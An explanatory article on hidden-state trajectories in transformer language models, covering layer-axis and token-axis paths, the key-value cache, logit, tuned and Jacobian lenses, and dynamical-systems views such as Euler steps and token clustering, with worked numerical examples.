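# Hidden-state trajectories in transformers: through the layers and across the tokens

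## What are the two trajectories, and how does a transformer produce them?

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each layer computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token. These vectors are the model's hidden states, and they form a grid with tokens along one side and layers along the other. A hidden-state trajectory is a path through this grid. Researchers trace such paths either up through the layers at a single token or from token to token at a single layer.

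Papers describe both paths using terms such as "attractor" and "chaos" from dynamical systems, the branch of mathematics that studies how things change step by step. The paths run through the same vectors, but the network produces their steps differently, and a statement that is true of one path may not be true of the other.

### From a text to a grid of vectors

The symbol h(t, l) denotes the hidden state at token position t after layer l. Positions run from 1 to T, the length of the text, and layers from 0 to L, where layer 0 is the input to the network. GPT-2-small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers each, and it accepts up to 1,024 tokens at once. Pakniyat (2026) writes out the whole computation in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*, using GPT-2-small as the reference case.

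The bottom row of the grid comes from a lookup. The model holds one learned vector for each of the 50,257 entries in its vocabulary and another for each position, and it adds the two:

    h(t, 0) = vector of the token at t + vector of the position t

Every layer then makes two additions:

    m(t, l) = h(t, l−1) + output of attention at t
    h(t, l) = m(t, l) + output of the MLP at t

The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, is a small network that works on one position at a time. In GPT-2-small it expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function to each and compresses the result back to 768.

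Attention is the only operation that moves information between positions. It computes a query, a key and a value vector from each hidden state from the previous layer. It compares the query at position t with the key at every position up to t, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to sum the values. Suppose the scores at the third token are 2, 1 and 0 for tokens one, two and three. Exponentiating them and dividing by the sum gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the value from token one contributes most to what attention adds. A causal mask sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, which makes its weight exactly zero. Each layer of GPT-2-small runs 12 of these attention operations, called heads, in parallel.

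Attention and the MLP only add to the hidden state, so h(t, l) equals h(t, 0) plus everything that layers 1 to l have added at position t. This running sum is called the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes it as the only channel that carries information between parts of the network across layers and positions, following a 2021 framework by Elhage and colleagues.

Both operations work on a normalised copy of the stream. Layer normalisation makes this copy by subtracting the mean of the 768 numbers and dividing by their standard deviation. The stream itself stays unnormalised until the top, where a final normalisation precedes the unembedding, a matrix that turns h(t, L) into a score, or logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. Methods called lenses produce such scores from lower layers too. Pakniyat shows that, apart from its learned gain and offset, the normalisation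 places every vector on a sphere whose radius is the square root of the number of dimensions, about 27.7 for GPT-2-small. Doubling the length of the final hidden state therefore leaves the logits practically unchanged.

### Which cells depend on which

This grid shows the hidden states of a three-layer model processing a four-token text, "The ferry leaves at". After the arrow, each cell lists the hidden states the model uses directly to compute that cell's state.

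| | 1: The | 2: ferry | 3: leaves | 4: at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | h(1,3) ← h(1,2) | h(2,3) ← h(1,2), h(2,2) | h(3,3) ← h(1,2), h(2,2), h(3,2) | h(4,3) ← h(1,2), h(2,2), h(3,2), h(4,2) |
| Layer 2 | h(1,2) ← h(1,1) | h(2,2) ← h(1,1), h(2,1) | h(3,2) ← h(1,1), h(2,1), h(3,1) | h(4,2) ← h(1,1), h(2,1), h(3,1), h(4,1) |
| Layer 1 | h(1,1) ← h(1,0) | h(2,1) ← h(1,0), h(2,0) | h(3,1) ← h(1,0), h(2,0), h(3,0) | h(4,1) ← h(1,0), h(2,0), h(3,0), h(4,0) |
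| Layer 0 | h(1,0) ← token 1 | h(2,0) ← token 2 | h(3,0) ← token 3 | h(4,0) ← token 4 |

Each cell takes input from its own position and all earlier positions in the layer below. It takes no input from positions to its right or from other cells in its own row. *Thinking Outside the Box* (DeLise and Cromelin, 2026) draws the same grid, with information flowing upward and to the right.

Cells also depend indirectly on cells they don't read. The cell h(4, 3) reads h(2, 2), which reads h(1, 1), and through such chains the top right cell depends on every cell in the rows below it. Cells in shallow layers depend on fewer cells. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that no cell can use an earlier position's state from its own depth or deeper, even when the model has already computed that state. For example, h(4, 1) cannot use h(1, 1), h(1, 2) or h(1, 3). The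 top row feeds only the unembedding.

### How the model extends a text

*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) divides generation into one prefill pass and a sequence of decode steps. The prefill pass fills the prompt's four columns together. The logits above "at" then give every vocabulary entry a probability of coming next, and a decoding rule picks one, say "noon". The model computes a fifth column for "noon", uses the logits at the top of that column to choose a sixth token, and so on. Each generation step runs one full forward pass for the newest position and chooses one token.

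A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of token is. The software divides all logits by the temperature before it converts them to probabilities. If only two tokens are possible and their logits differ by 1, the token with the higher logit has a probability of 73% at temperature 1 and 88% at temperature 0.5. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it has no sampling noise. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) treats it as the limit in which the temperature goes to zero.

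To compute the fifth column, attention needs the keys and values of the four earlier positions at every layer. The model does not have to recompute them, because a new token changes nothing to its left. Pakniyat proves this row by row. In the bottom row, each vector depends only on its own token and position, so appending "noon" does not change the first four. If the first four cells of a row are unchanged, the first four cells of the row above are unchanged too, because the mask gives "noon" a weight of zero at those positions, and normalisation and the MLP treat each position separately. The same argument applies to each row up to the top layer.

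Software therefore stores the old keys and values in a key-value cache and computes only the new column. The cache and the next token together determine the next logits exactly, by the same proof.

A cached key or value can hold information about earlier tokens as well as its own, because the hidden state it is computed from already includes information from them. DeLise and Cromelin tested how much. They limited the cache of five models to the latest 512 positions, placed a secret code in the text and asked for it just after the code's own cache entry had left that window. With four candidate answers, guessing would have been right 25% of the time. Muse Glimmer 30B ranked the right code first in all 100 trials, Mistral 7B in 97 and Qwen2.5 0.5B in 32. Where a model succeeded, the information must have come from the cached entries of later tokens.

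Because new tokens don't change old columns, trajectories are also quick to record. A researcher can feed all the tokens of a finished text to the model at once and obtain every column in a single pass. This is called teacher forcing, a term from training, where the input at each position is the true token of an existing text rather than the model's own guess. The columns can be computed in parallel because, as Wang and colleagues explain, the cells must be computed in order across layers but not across tokens.

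When the model itself wrote the text, the pass recovers the hidden states of the original generation, provided that the tokens and weights are the same and the context has not overflowed in between. Although chance played a part in picking the tokens, once they are fixed, computing the hidden states involves no randomness. The match is exact only in ideal arithmetic. Jaca, Török and Benedek cite work in *Chaos in reason* (2026) in which rounding and the way a graphics processor batches its inputs led to different outputs.

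### The two paths on the grid

The layer-axis trajectory at position t is the sequence h(t, 0), h(t, 1), ..., h(t, L). In the example, the trajectory for "leaves" is the third column, read from the bottom up. The token-axis trajectory at layer l is the sequence h(1, l), h(2, l), ..., h(T, l), which is a row read from left to right. A text of 1,024 tokens in GPT-2-small has 1,024 layer-axis trajectories of 13 points each and 13 token-axis trajectories of 1,024 points each, all drawn from the same 13,312 vectors.

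In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, Furuya and Tanimura (2026) measure both trajectories on one grid. Their layer step is the distance between h(t, l) and h(t, l−1), and their time step is the distance between h(t, l) and h(t−1, l). The difference between two successive layers is exactly what attention and the MLP added there, but nothing in the network adds the difference between two successive tokens. The model computes h(3, 2) and h(4, 2) in separate columns, and neither is an input to the other. At layer 0, the token-axis path only records which tokens follow which, so Furuya and Tanimura leave that row out of their final statistic.

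Many studies use a single row. *ControlJEPA* (2026) uses the top one, just before the unembedding. It also notes that the usual training objective, which scores the prediction at each position, does not explicitly constrain the shape of the path across tokens.

### State, update rule and complete state

Math Insight's *Dynamical system definition* defines a dynamical system as a set of possible states, a set of times and a rule for how the state evolves. In a savings account, for example, the balance is the state, "add 2% interest" is the rule, and the list of year-end balances is the trajectory.

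If the bank pays 2% every year, the account is an autonomous system because the same rule applies at every step. If it pays 2% in the first year and 3% in the second, the system is non-autonomous, and the saver needs to know both the balance and the year to work out the next balance.

A complete state contains enough information to determine the next state, or its probabilities, without any more knowledge of the past. The position of a ball in flight is incomplete, because a rising ball and a falling ball can pass through the same point. Position and velocity together are complete if the forces are known. Probabilities are needed for systems that involve chance. The Santa Fe Institute's entry *dynamical system* calls these stochastic, and distinguishes them from deterministic systems, whose solutions are exact.

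The vector is called a "hidden state" by convention, and it is not necessarily complete in this sense.

### Other names for the same directions

Jaca and colleagues call the path through the layers vertical and the path of the newest token's state across generation steps horizontal. They classify the vertical path as non-autonomous because each layer has its own weights. Wang and colleagues use the same two words for the axes of the grid. *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) calls the vertical path a token's "residual trajectory".

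Farid describes three processes as clocks. One clock counts layers and another counts generated tokens, with each tick of the token clock containing a full run through the layers. The third tracks training, during which an optimiser changes the weights that stay fixed in the other two processes.

The papers use these terms in conflicting ways. For Furuya and Tanimura, "time" means tokens, while Farid also has a "layer time". Pakniyat uses "spatial" both for the passage through the layers and for the mixing of information across tokens. The same paper criticises control theorists because they "routinely conflate" depth with generation.

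### What the architecture settles

Some models depart from the standard design by limiting attention to a fixed window of recent positions. Mistral 7B does this in every layer, while Muse Glimmer alternates three such layers with one that attends to the full context. DeLise and Cromelin calculate that with a window of W positions, a state after L layers can depend on tokens up to L × (W − 1) positions back, because information can move W − 1 positions further at each layer.

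Looped transformers pass each token through the same stack of layers several times, reusing weights along the depth. *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) compares them with ordinary transformers. The model of Wang and colleagues mixes the previous token's top-layer state into the next input, which adds a direct link between successive tokens that the standard grid lacks. With this link, the model can no longer train on all positions in one exact pass, so the team approximates the link with several parallel passes.

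For the standard design, the differences are as follows. The range for the number of layers is Farid's.

| | Layer-axis trajectory | Token-axis trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | L, fixed by the design; between 6 and about 100 | T − 1, which grows with the text |
| Weights | Each layer has its own | Every position uses the same ones |
| Randomness | None once the input tokens are fixed | In the choice of each token; none under greedy decoding or teacher forcing |
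| Carried forward | The residual stream at that position, with additions from earlier positions one layer down | The chosen token and the key-value cache |
| Is the previous point a direct input to the next? | Yes | No |

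## What does a lens show along the layers?

A lens makes a layer-axis trajectory readable by turning the vector at each layer into a ranked list of words. The blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) introduced the logit lens, the oldest lens still in wide use.

### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to a hidden state from a lower layer:

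    p(t, l) = softmax( U · norm( h(t, l) ) )

U is the unembedding matrix, norm is the normalisation, and softmax turns scores into probabilities, just as it turns attention scores into weights. At the last layer, l = L, the formula gives the model's real output. At earlier layers, it gives the output the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing.

This example uses the position of "at" in "The ferry leaves at", this time in an imaginary model with five layers and a four-word vocabulary. The scores below are invented.

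| Layer | at | the | night | noon | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | noon, 93% |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | noon, 64% |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | night, 64% |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | the, 53% |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | the, 61% |
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | at, 92% |

At layer 1, exponentiating the four scores gives 1, 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and 7.39 is 61% of the total.

The path starts at "at" and ends at "noon" because the output at each position predicts the following token (the shift by one). If the decoding rule picks "noon", the next column starts from the vector for "noon" and ends near the token predicted to follow it. In GPT-2, layer 0 decodes to the current token because the model uses the same matrix to look up tokens and to score them. A model with separate matrices may not show this pattern.

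Nostalgebraist tried the lens on the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, using the abstract of the GPT-3 paper as the text. After "model with 175", the top token was "million" in some lower layers and a comma in the final layer. The correct word was "billion", so the path converged on the model's prediction, which was wrong.

The current token did not fade out gradually in these experiments. Nostalgebraist compared the readouts using KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. After a single layer, the readout already resembled the final output more than the input. The jump was much smaller when measured against the input instead of the final output, and the current token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000.

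A commenter on the post pointed out that KL divergence is not a distance, because it depends on the order of the two distributions, and the divergences along a route through a third distribution can add up to less than the direct one. A list of KL values therefore doesn't trace a path through a space. The top token is an even rougher guide to how far the hidden state has moved. In the table, "the" stays on top from layer 1 to layer 2 although the scores change, while a one-point shift in two scores is enough to replace "night" with "noon".

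### Why early layers decode badly

Nostalgebraist describes an imaginary network that does the same computation as GPT-2, except that every layer first rotates its vectors. The rotation would lose no information, but the logit lens would output nonsense. Real transformers mostly avoid this because each layer adds to the residual stream, so directions in the final layer tend to mean something similar a few layers earlier. Some papers compare this addition to an Euler step in solving a differential equation.

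Further down, the similarity weakens. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarises earlier measurements of the covariance of hidden states, which is how their numbers vary together. The further apart two layers were, the more their covariances differed. The same work found that the logit lens is biased towards certain tokens, is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

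Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens in 2023 to correct this. It translates each hidden state before decoding it:

    p(t, l) = softmax( U · norm( A_l · h(t, l) + b_l ) )

Each layer has its own affine map, made up of a matrix A_l and a vector b_l. Training adjusts A_l and b_l to minimize the KL divergence between the readout and the model's final output, without changing the model itself.

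A map trained this way can match the output without revealing much about the hidden state. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by their employer, Anthropic. In the first third of the layers, the tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens, but when they removed b_l, the two gave almost identical readouts. The advantage therefore came from b_l, which is the same for every text.

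### Early guesses and late settling

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used tuned lenses to follow predictions through four open models. They cut off English Wikipedia passages at random points and recorded each layer's top prediction for the next token. The ten most frequent tokens account for about a quarter of the corpus. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, they made up more than 75% of the top predictions, compared with 33% of the final predictions. The upper layers changed about 80% of these early predictions, and nearly all of the early predictions of rare words.

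Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine". Early layers have incorporated little context, so their best prediction is a common word. Later layers replace it with one that fits the passage.

However, the lens could also be a source of these common words, because a vector b_l that does not depend on the text would favour them as the best fixed prediction. Gupta and colleagues checked for this by retraining the lens with 1,000 times fewer updates for the most frequent token, but that token still dominated the early-layer readouts. This makes a simple training artefact less likely, though the retrained lens still included a fitted b_l. The plain logit lens has no b_l, and nostalgebraist found that its earliest readouts on GPT-2 were simple guesses about as often as they were oddities such as "Garland". It remains unclear how much of the early guessing comes from the four models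 and how much from the lens. Gurnee and colleagues measured the effect of b_l, but only in a different model.

The later part of the account has better support, from an experiment that did not need a lens. Gupta and colleagues gave Pythia-6.9B multiple-choice questions with the options A to D, and separately asked it to label sentences as positive or negative. They then copied the hidden state from a labelling run into the same layer of a multiple-choice run. The model still answered with a letter when the layer was early, but beyond a certain depth it answered "positive" or "negative". The switch came at about the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options above every other token.

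They also found that some tokens need more depth than others. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers, words such as "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. In Pythia's three-token answers to factual questions, such as "New York City", the first token emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Each token has its own trajectory through the layers, and the later ones start with more of the answer already in the text.

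A token that the lens ranks first at one layer can lose that rank at a later layer. *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers* (2025) measured the gap between the layer where the correct token first ranks first and the layer from which it stays first. For GPT-2 answering questions about a set of documents, the gap was widest when the relevant document was in the middle of the set.

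This process ends at the settling layer, the lowest layer from which the top token matches the final one all the way up. The example above settles at layer 4. Settling depth rescales the layer number to run from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last, so the example has a settling depth of 0.75. Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, measured the settling layer in six open models of 7 to 21 billion parameters. Each model continued nine prompts under greedy decoding, and Hu read every layer with the plain logit lens.

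In five of the six models, more than half of the tokens settled at a depth of 0.75 or above. The share ranged from 33% in Llama-3.1-8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B, where the median depth was 0.87. The readouts had already narrowed to a few candidates around the middle of the stack. Hu also cites work by Chen and colleagues in which the share of tokens still changing in late layers correlated with accuracy.

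These depths are probably overestimates, because the logit lens is inaccurate at lower layers. A prediction that is already stable but represented in different directions from the final layer's would look unsettled. The figure for Llama-3.1-8B may be low because its text was repetitive. It was the only model in the group without further training after pre-training, and under greedy decoding it fell into loops, producing 45 distinct tokens in one run of 2,048.

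### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues proposed a lens in July 2026 that calculates its map from the model instead of training it to match the output. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here, each entry gives the change in one number of a final hidden state when one number of a lower hidden state changes slightly. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses the average of many such tables:

    J_l = average of ∂h(t′, L) / ∂h(t, l)
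    p(t, l) = softmax( U · norm( J_l · h(t, l) ) )

The average covers 1,000 text samples, all positions t in them, and all positions t′ from t onwards. If J_l is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the J-lens becomes the logit lens.

To see the difference, suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. The unembedding scores "noon" by the first and "night" by the second, and the layers above l usually move the first number to the second position. The logit lens decodes the state (3, 0) as "noon". Multiplying the state by J_l gives (0, 3), which decodes as "night", the word the state would in fact promote.

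*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, draws a similar distinction. The older lenses mainly estimate the next token, while the J-lens describes how a hidden state influences the model's outputs.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens gave mostly noise in the first third of the layers. From there to about 92% of the depth, the readouts often named things the model was working on, and in the last few layers they switched to the next token. In one test, the model had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while working out 3² − 2 without writing it down. At the fragment "ook" in "crookedly", the readout went from "arithmetic" to "nine" and then "seven" through the layers, and changed to "edly", the next fragment of the text, only at the end.

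Guess-then-refine describes this path poorly, because "nine" is not an early guess at "edly". A tuned lens would probably miss the intermediate step. On one question, the model reached the answer "red" by way of "Mars". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the depth onwards, while the J-lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" in turn. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but before 58% of the depth it produced fragments such as "vah". Part of the smooth refinement in tuned-lens studies may therefore come from training the lens on the final answer.

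Gurnee and colleagues repeated the comparison on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate step that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The J-lens recovered these steps best in all six sets, and the tuned lens came last. But the tuned lens was best at predicting the model's next token, and the J-lens was worst.

This reversal is relevant to an informal replication that reported failure on two small GPT-2 models. The J-lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small, and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Gurnee and colleagues would expect this result. But the J-lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, which is harder to explain, because the method averages over later positions. The replication fitted its lens on at most 150 texts, but that may not explain the failure, since Gurnee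 and colleagues report that ten were enough to beat the other lenses on their own tests. The replication did not test known intermediate steps, so the main claim remains untested on GPT-2.

Evidence from other open models is more favourable. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested 19 language models of 410 million to 14 billion parameters. For each of 300 words, the experiment added the word's J-lens direction to the hidden states about halfway up the stack. In 18 of the models, this made the intended word the top choice among 1,500 candidates at least 92% of the time. In Qwen3-8B, the rate was 52% at that depth and 98.7% at a higher layer. The smallest of these models is close in size to GPT-2 medium, so small size alone probably doesn't rule the method out. However, the experiment tested whether the directions can steer a model, which is different from testing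 whether they can be used to read its hidden states.

Gurnee and colleagues still find the logit lens very useful in later layers, but find the tuned lens less useful for studying intermediate steps. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes a revised J-lens that sorts each layer's hidden states into eight clusters and averages the Jacobian separately for each, because a single average hides differences between contexts.

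### Does the path preview later text?

A logit-lens or tuned-lens path consists of readouts of a single prediction at successive layers. In the ferry example, all six rows concern the token right after "at", not any later token.

A hidden state could still carry information about those tokens. Pal and colleagues tested this in 2023 with *Future Lens*, which tries to predict several subsequent tokens from one hidden state. Later studies looked for signs of planning. Hu cites work on poetry by Lindsey and colleagues, which found features that represented several possible end-words for a line at once and steered the line towards them.

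The J-lens continues this work in a different form by including effects on later positions in its average. A high rank means that the state tends, across many contexts, to make a word more likely at the current position or a later one. The rank doesn't show where the word will appear, or whether it will appear at all. For example, "seven" was in the readout during the copying task, but not in the copied sentence.

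Gurnee and colleagues found the same with a word they injected themselves. In a user message, they told the model that someone might have implanted a thought, and they added the J-lens direction for "lightning" to that message's hidden states. The model named lightning when it reported what it had detected, and the injection did not make it write the word earlier in its reply.

When the software samples tokens at random, no hidden state at position t can determine the later text, because the random choices happen after the model computes that state.

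### Does the model use what the lens decodes?

With a lens, the researcher multiplies a lower layer's hidden state by the unembedding, which the model itself does only at the top layer. The lens may therefore reveal information that is present in the hidden state but that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the decoded part of the hidden state and see what happens to the output.

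Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The J-lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they replaced the component along the "Soccer" direction with an equal one along the "Rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby". Across many categories, such swaps brought the new word into the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials.

They also split the hidden-state patterns for whole concepts into a part made of a few J-lens directions and a remainder. Swapping the first part worked in 59% of trials and swapping the remainder in 5%, even though the remainder held about 93% of the variance. These results are good evidence that the model uses the J-lens directions when it reports a concept. They don't show that every word in a lens path reflects something the model uses, and a path published without an intervention lacks this kind of evidence.

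A word's absence from the readout is also weak evidence that the model isn't using the idea. In another test, the model had to continue a passage written in the past tense. It chose a suitable next word, so it was using the tense, but "past" never appeared among the top J-lens readouts. It appeared only when the model had to answer a question about when the events took place. All three lenses can also show only tokens in the vocabulary, so an idea without a single-token name can show up in pieces or not at all. "Prompt injection", for example, appears in the J-lens as two separate words.

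## In what sense are the layers a dynamical system?

A forward pass fits the definition of a dynamical system, with the hidden states as the state, the layer number as time, and each layer as the rule for one step. Many papers go further and treat the layers as snapshots of smooth motion governed by a differential equation, which is an extra claim about the network that can be false.

### The residual update as an Euler step

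A differential equation gives the velocity of a moving point x at each time s:

    dx/ds = v(x, s)

Euler's method approximates the motion by following the current velocity in a straight line for a short time ε, then working out the velocity again:

    x(s + ε) = x(s) + ε · v(x(s), s)

The exact solution of dx/ds = x, starting from x = 1, reaches 2.718 at s = 1. A single step of size 1 gives 2, four steps of 0.25 give 2.44, and ten steps of 0.1 give 2.59.

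If f_l stands for everything that the next layer's attention and MLP add to the residual stream, then

    h(l+1) = h(l) + f_l(h(l))

This has the form of an Euler step with ε = 1 and velocity f_l. Farid traces the observation to three 2017 papers on residual networks, an earlier design whose layers also add to a running vector. In 2018, Chen and colleagues reversed the idea with neural ordinary differential equations (neural ODEs), which replace the stack of layers with a differential equation that software solves numerically.

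In a transformer layer, attention moves the vector first, and the MLP then moves it from its new position. *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) compares this to a splitting scheme, a numerical method that divides the velocity into parts and applies them in turn.

### When no smooth path fits

Any list of points can be written as "previous point plus difference", so the form of the equation proves little. The differential equation is informative only if its solution stays close to the network's path.

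Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, worked out how far apart the two can be. Their network has L layers and divides each addition by L:

    x(l+1) = x(l) + (1/L) · f_l(x(l))

They fitted a smooth velocity through the functions f_l and proved a limit on the gap between the network's path and the solution:

    gap ≤ C · (e^K − 1) / (2 · K · L)

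K measures how sharply the velocity can change between nearby points, and C is the largest acceleration. If C and K stayed the same, doubling the number of layers would halve this limit. But C also depends on how much f_l changes from one layer to the next. If neighbouring layers do very different things, the velocity has to change completely within a time of 1/L, so C grows in proportion to L, which cancels the benefit of extra layers.

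In one example, the weights alternate between −1 and 1 from layer to layer, and each layer adds its squared weight divided by L, the number of layers. Starting from 0, the network always ends at 1. A smooth curve through the weights has to pass through 0 between layers, which brings the average of its square down to 1/3. The differential equation therefore ends at 1/3, and the gap of 2/3 remains however many layers the network has.

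Sander and colleagues also trained a 300-layer network to compute −x²/2, and its paths crossed. Solutions of a differential equation in one dimension can't cross, because two solutions that met would have the same velocity and stay together from then on. The network's paths can cross because the state jumps from one layer to the next.

They did prove that if every f_l is linear, the network starts with a small error, and neighbouring layers start with similar weights, then training keeps the weights similar and the network approaches a differential equation as L grows. The proof doesn't cover transformers, whose layers are nonlinear and normally lack the factor 1/L. Farid notes that some methods for stabilising transformer training in effect choose a step size, for example by scaling down what each layer adds at the start of training.

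A trained transformer has a fixed number of layers, so nobody can add more to see whether its path approaches a smooth curve. Concepts that describe behaviour after unlimited time, such as attractors, apply to the layers only in a finite-time form. Because the layers form a non-autonomous system, the complete state must include the layer number.

### One position is not a complete state

The word "leaves" is the third token in both "The ferry leaves" and "Some autumn leaves". Its token and position vectors are the same in both, so h(3, 0) is identical. After the first layer, the two hidden states differ because attention has added information from different preceding words. Two layer-axis trajectories can start at the same point and separate. So one position's hidden state and the layer number are not enough to predict its hidden state after the next layer.

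The complete state is the whole row of the grid up to that position:

    H(l) = [ h(1, l), h(2, l), ..., h(t, l) ]
    H(l+1) = F_l( H(l) )

Because of the causal mask, computing the next state at one position doesn't require the states at later positions. For a text of 1,024 tokens in GPT-2-small, H(l), the hidden states of all tokens at layer l, contains 786,432 numbers. The trajectory of a single token through the layers includes 768 of them.

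The mask also keeps position t from affecting earlier positions. Those positions therefore act on the path of position t as an external input that changes at every layer and differs from text to text.

### Tokens as interacting particles

Geshkovski and colleagues study the whole row at once. In their model, each token is a particle x_i on a sphere of radius 1, and depth is a continuous time s:

    dx_i/ds = P_i( Σ_j a_ij · x_j )
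    a_ij = exp(β · ⟨x_i, x_j⟩) / Σ_k exp(β · ⟨x_i, x_k⟩)

Here ⟨x_i, x_j⟩ is the cosine of the angle between two particles, a_ij is an attention weight, and β controls how strongly attention favours similar tokens. P_i removes the part of the pull that points along x_i, so the particle stays on the sphere. This projection stands in for layer normalisation.

Under the equation, two particles on a circle separated by an angle θ move towards each other, each at a speed of a · sin θ, where a is the attention weight it gives the other. With β = 0, the weight is always 0.5, and particles 90° apart move at 0.5 radians per unit of depth. With β = 5, particles 90° apart move at only 0.007, while particles 20° apart move at 0.145, more than 20 times faster. At high β, nearby tokens therefore merge quickly while distant groups barely move.

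By the main clustering theorem, the particles converge to a single point as depth goes to infinity. This holds in three or more dimensions, at any β, and from almost every starting arrangement. One exception is a pair of particles at exactly opposite points, which stays still because sin 180° is zero. Geshkovski and colleagues take this theorem from earlier work and add that convergence is exponentially fast when the space has at least as many dimensions as there are tokens.

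The theorem assumes that the query, key and value matrices are all the identity matrix at every depth, and that the model has one attention head, no MLP and no causal mask. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues also analysed other fixed matrices in *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023), where the tokens gather around limiting shapes that depend on the value matrix and the starting tokens. Later work still simplifies the architecture heavily. For example, *Quantifying Concentration Phenomena of Mean-Field Transformers in the Low-Temperature Regime* (2026) uses a single head, no MLP and infinite depth.

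A language model whose tokens had all merged would make the same prediction at every position. The particle model avoids this at finite depth because its tokens quickly form a few clusters, which then merge in pairs much more slowly. *A multiscale analysis of mean-field transformers in the moderate interaction regime* (Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi, 2025) describes a phase before clustering, in which the tokens collapse onto a low-dimensional space.

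Physicists call such long-lived but temporary states metastable. In *Emergence of meta-stable clustering in mean-field transformer models* (2024), Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi proved that many tokens starting from uniformly random positions stay close to such states, in a pattern set by β. Farid cites a separate 2024 proof that states with several clusters last for an exponentially long time. A real network could therefore reach its last layer long before its clusters merge. In *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025), Rigollet adds that the choice of normalisation changes how fast tokens draw together.

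### Do tokens cluster in real models?

Geshkovski and colleagues looked for clustering in ALBERT XLarge v2, a trained model that reuses the same weights at every layer. They ran one Wikipedia paragraph through it and measured the cosine between every pair of tokens. More pairs had cosines near 1 as depth increased through the model's 24 layers, and running it for 48 layers strengthened the effect. This result comes from one text and a model unusually close to the theory, which also assumes constant weights.

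Farid measured how closely tokens' hidden states align in GPT-2, whose weights differ between layers, using 20 prompts. The measure, called the order parameter, is the length of the average hidden state after each token's state is scaled to length 1. It equals 1 when all the states point the same way. Its square is the average cosine over all pairs of tokens, including each token paired with itself.

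With random weights, the order parameter rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the layers, so the average cosine rose from about 0.04 to 0.64. In the trained model, the order parameter started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87 through all twelve layers. The tokens already pointed in similar directions at the input, and the layers did not steadily bring them closer together.

Farid suggests that the learned matrices, the MLPs and the finite depth may counteract clustering, but has not tested this. The random-weight model also has MLPs, several heads and twelve layers, yet its tokens still aligned. The difference must therefore depend at least partly on the trained weights.

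However, an order parameter of 0.8 could come from one loose cluster or from several tight clusters that share a common direction, so it does not rule out metastable clusters in the trained model.

### A rule fitted to recorded paths

Other researchers have fitted an update rule to recorded hidden states. In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024) cut Thoreau's *Walden* into thousands of 50-token pieces. They ran each piece through GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and hidden states of 1,024 numbers, and recorded the last token's trajectory through the layers.

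The trajectories stayed close together. Keeping only the 256 most important directions after each layer changed the output probabilities little, with a KL divergence from the originals of about a tenth of its value for unrelated texts.

They then predicted the hidden state k layers ahead with this rule:

    h(l+k) = R(l+k) · S(l, k) · R(l)ᵀ · h(l) + w

R(l) contains the main axes of the cloud that all the hidden states form at layer l. The rule expresses a hidden state in terms of these axes, scales each coordinate by as much as the cloud stretches or shrinks along that axis, and rotates the result onto the axes of the later cloud. The remainder w looked like Gaussian noise with a mean of zero and the same variance in every direction. This variance grew by about 20% per layer.

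The predicted clouds closely matched the real ones, but the method guarantees part of this match. It takes the axes and widths from the real cloud at the later layer, so these match even if individual points land in the wrong places. The regular pattern in w is stronger evidence, because the method does not force it.

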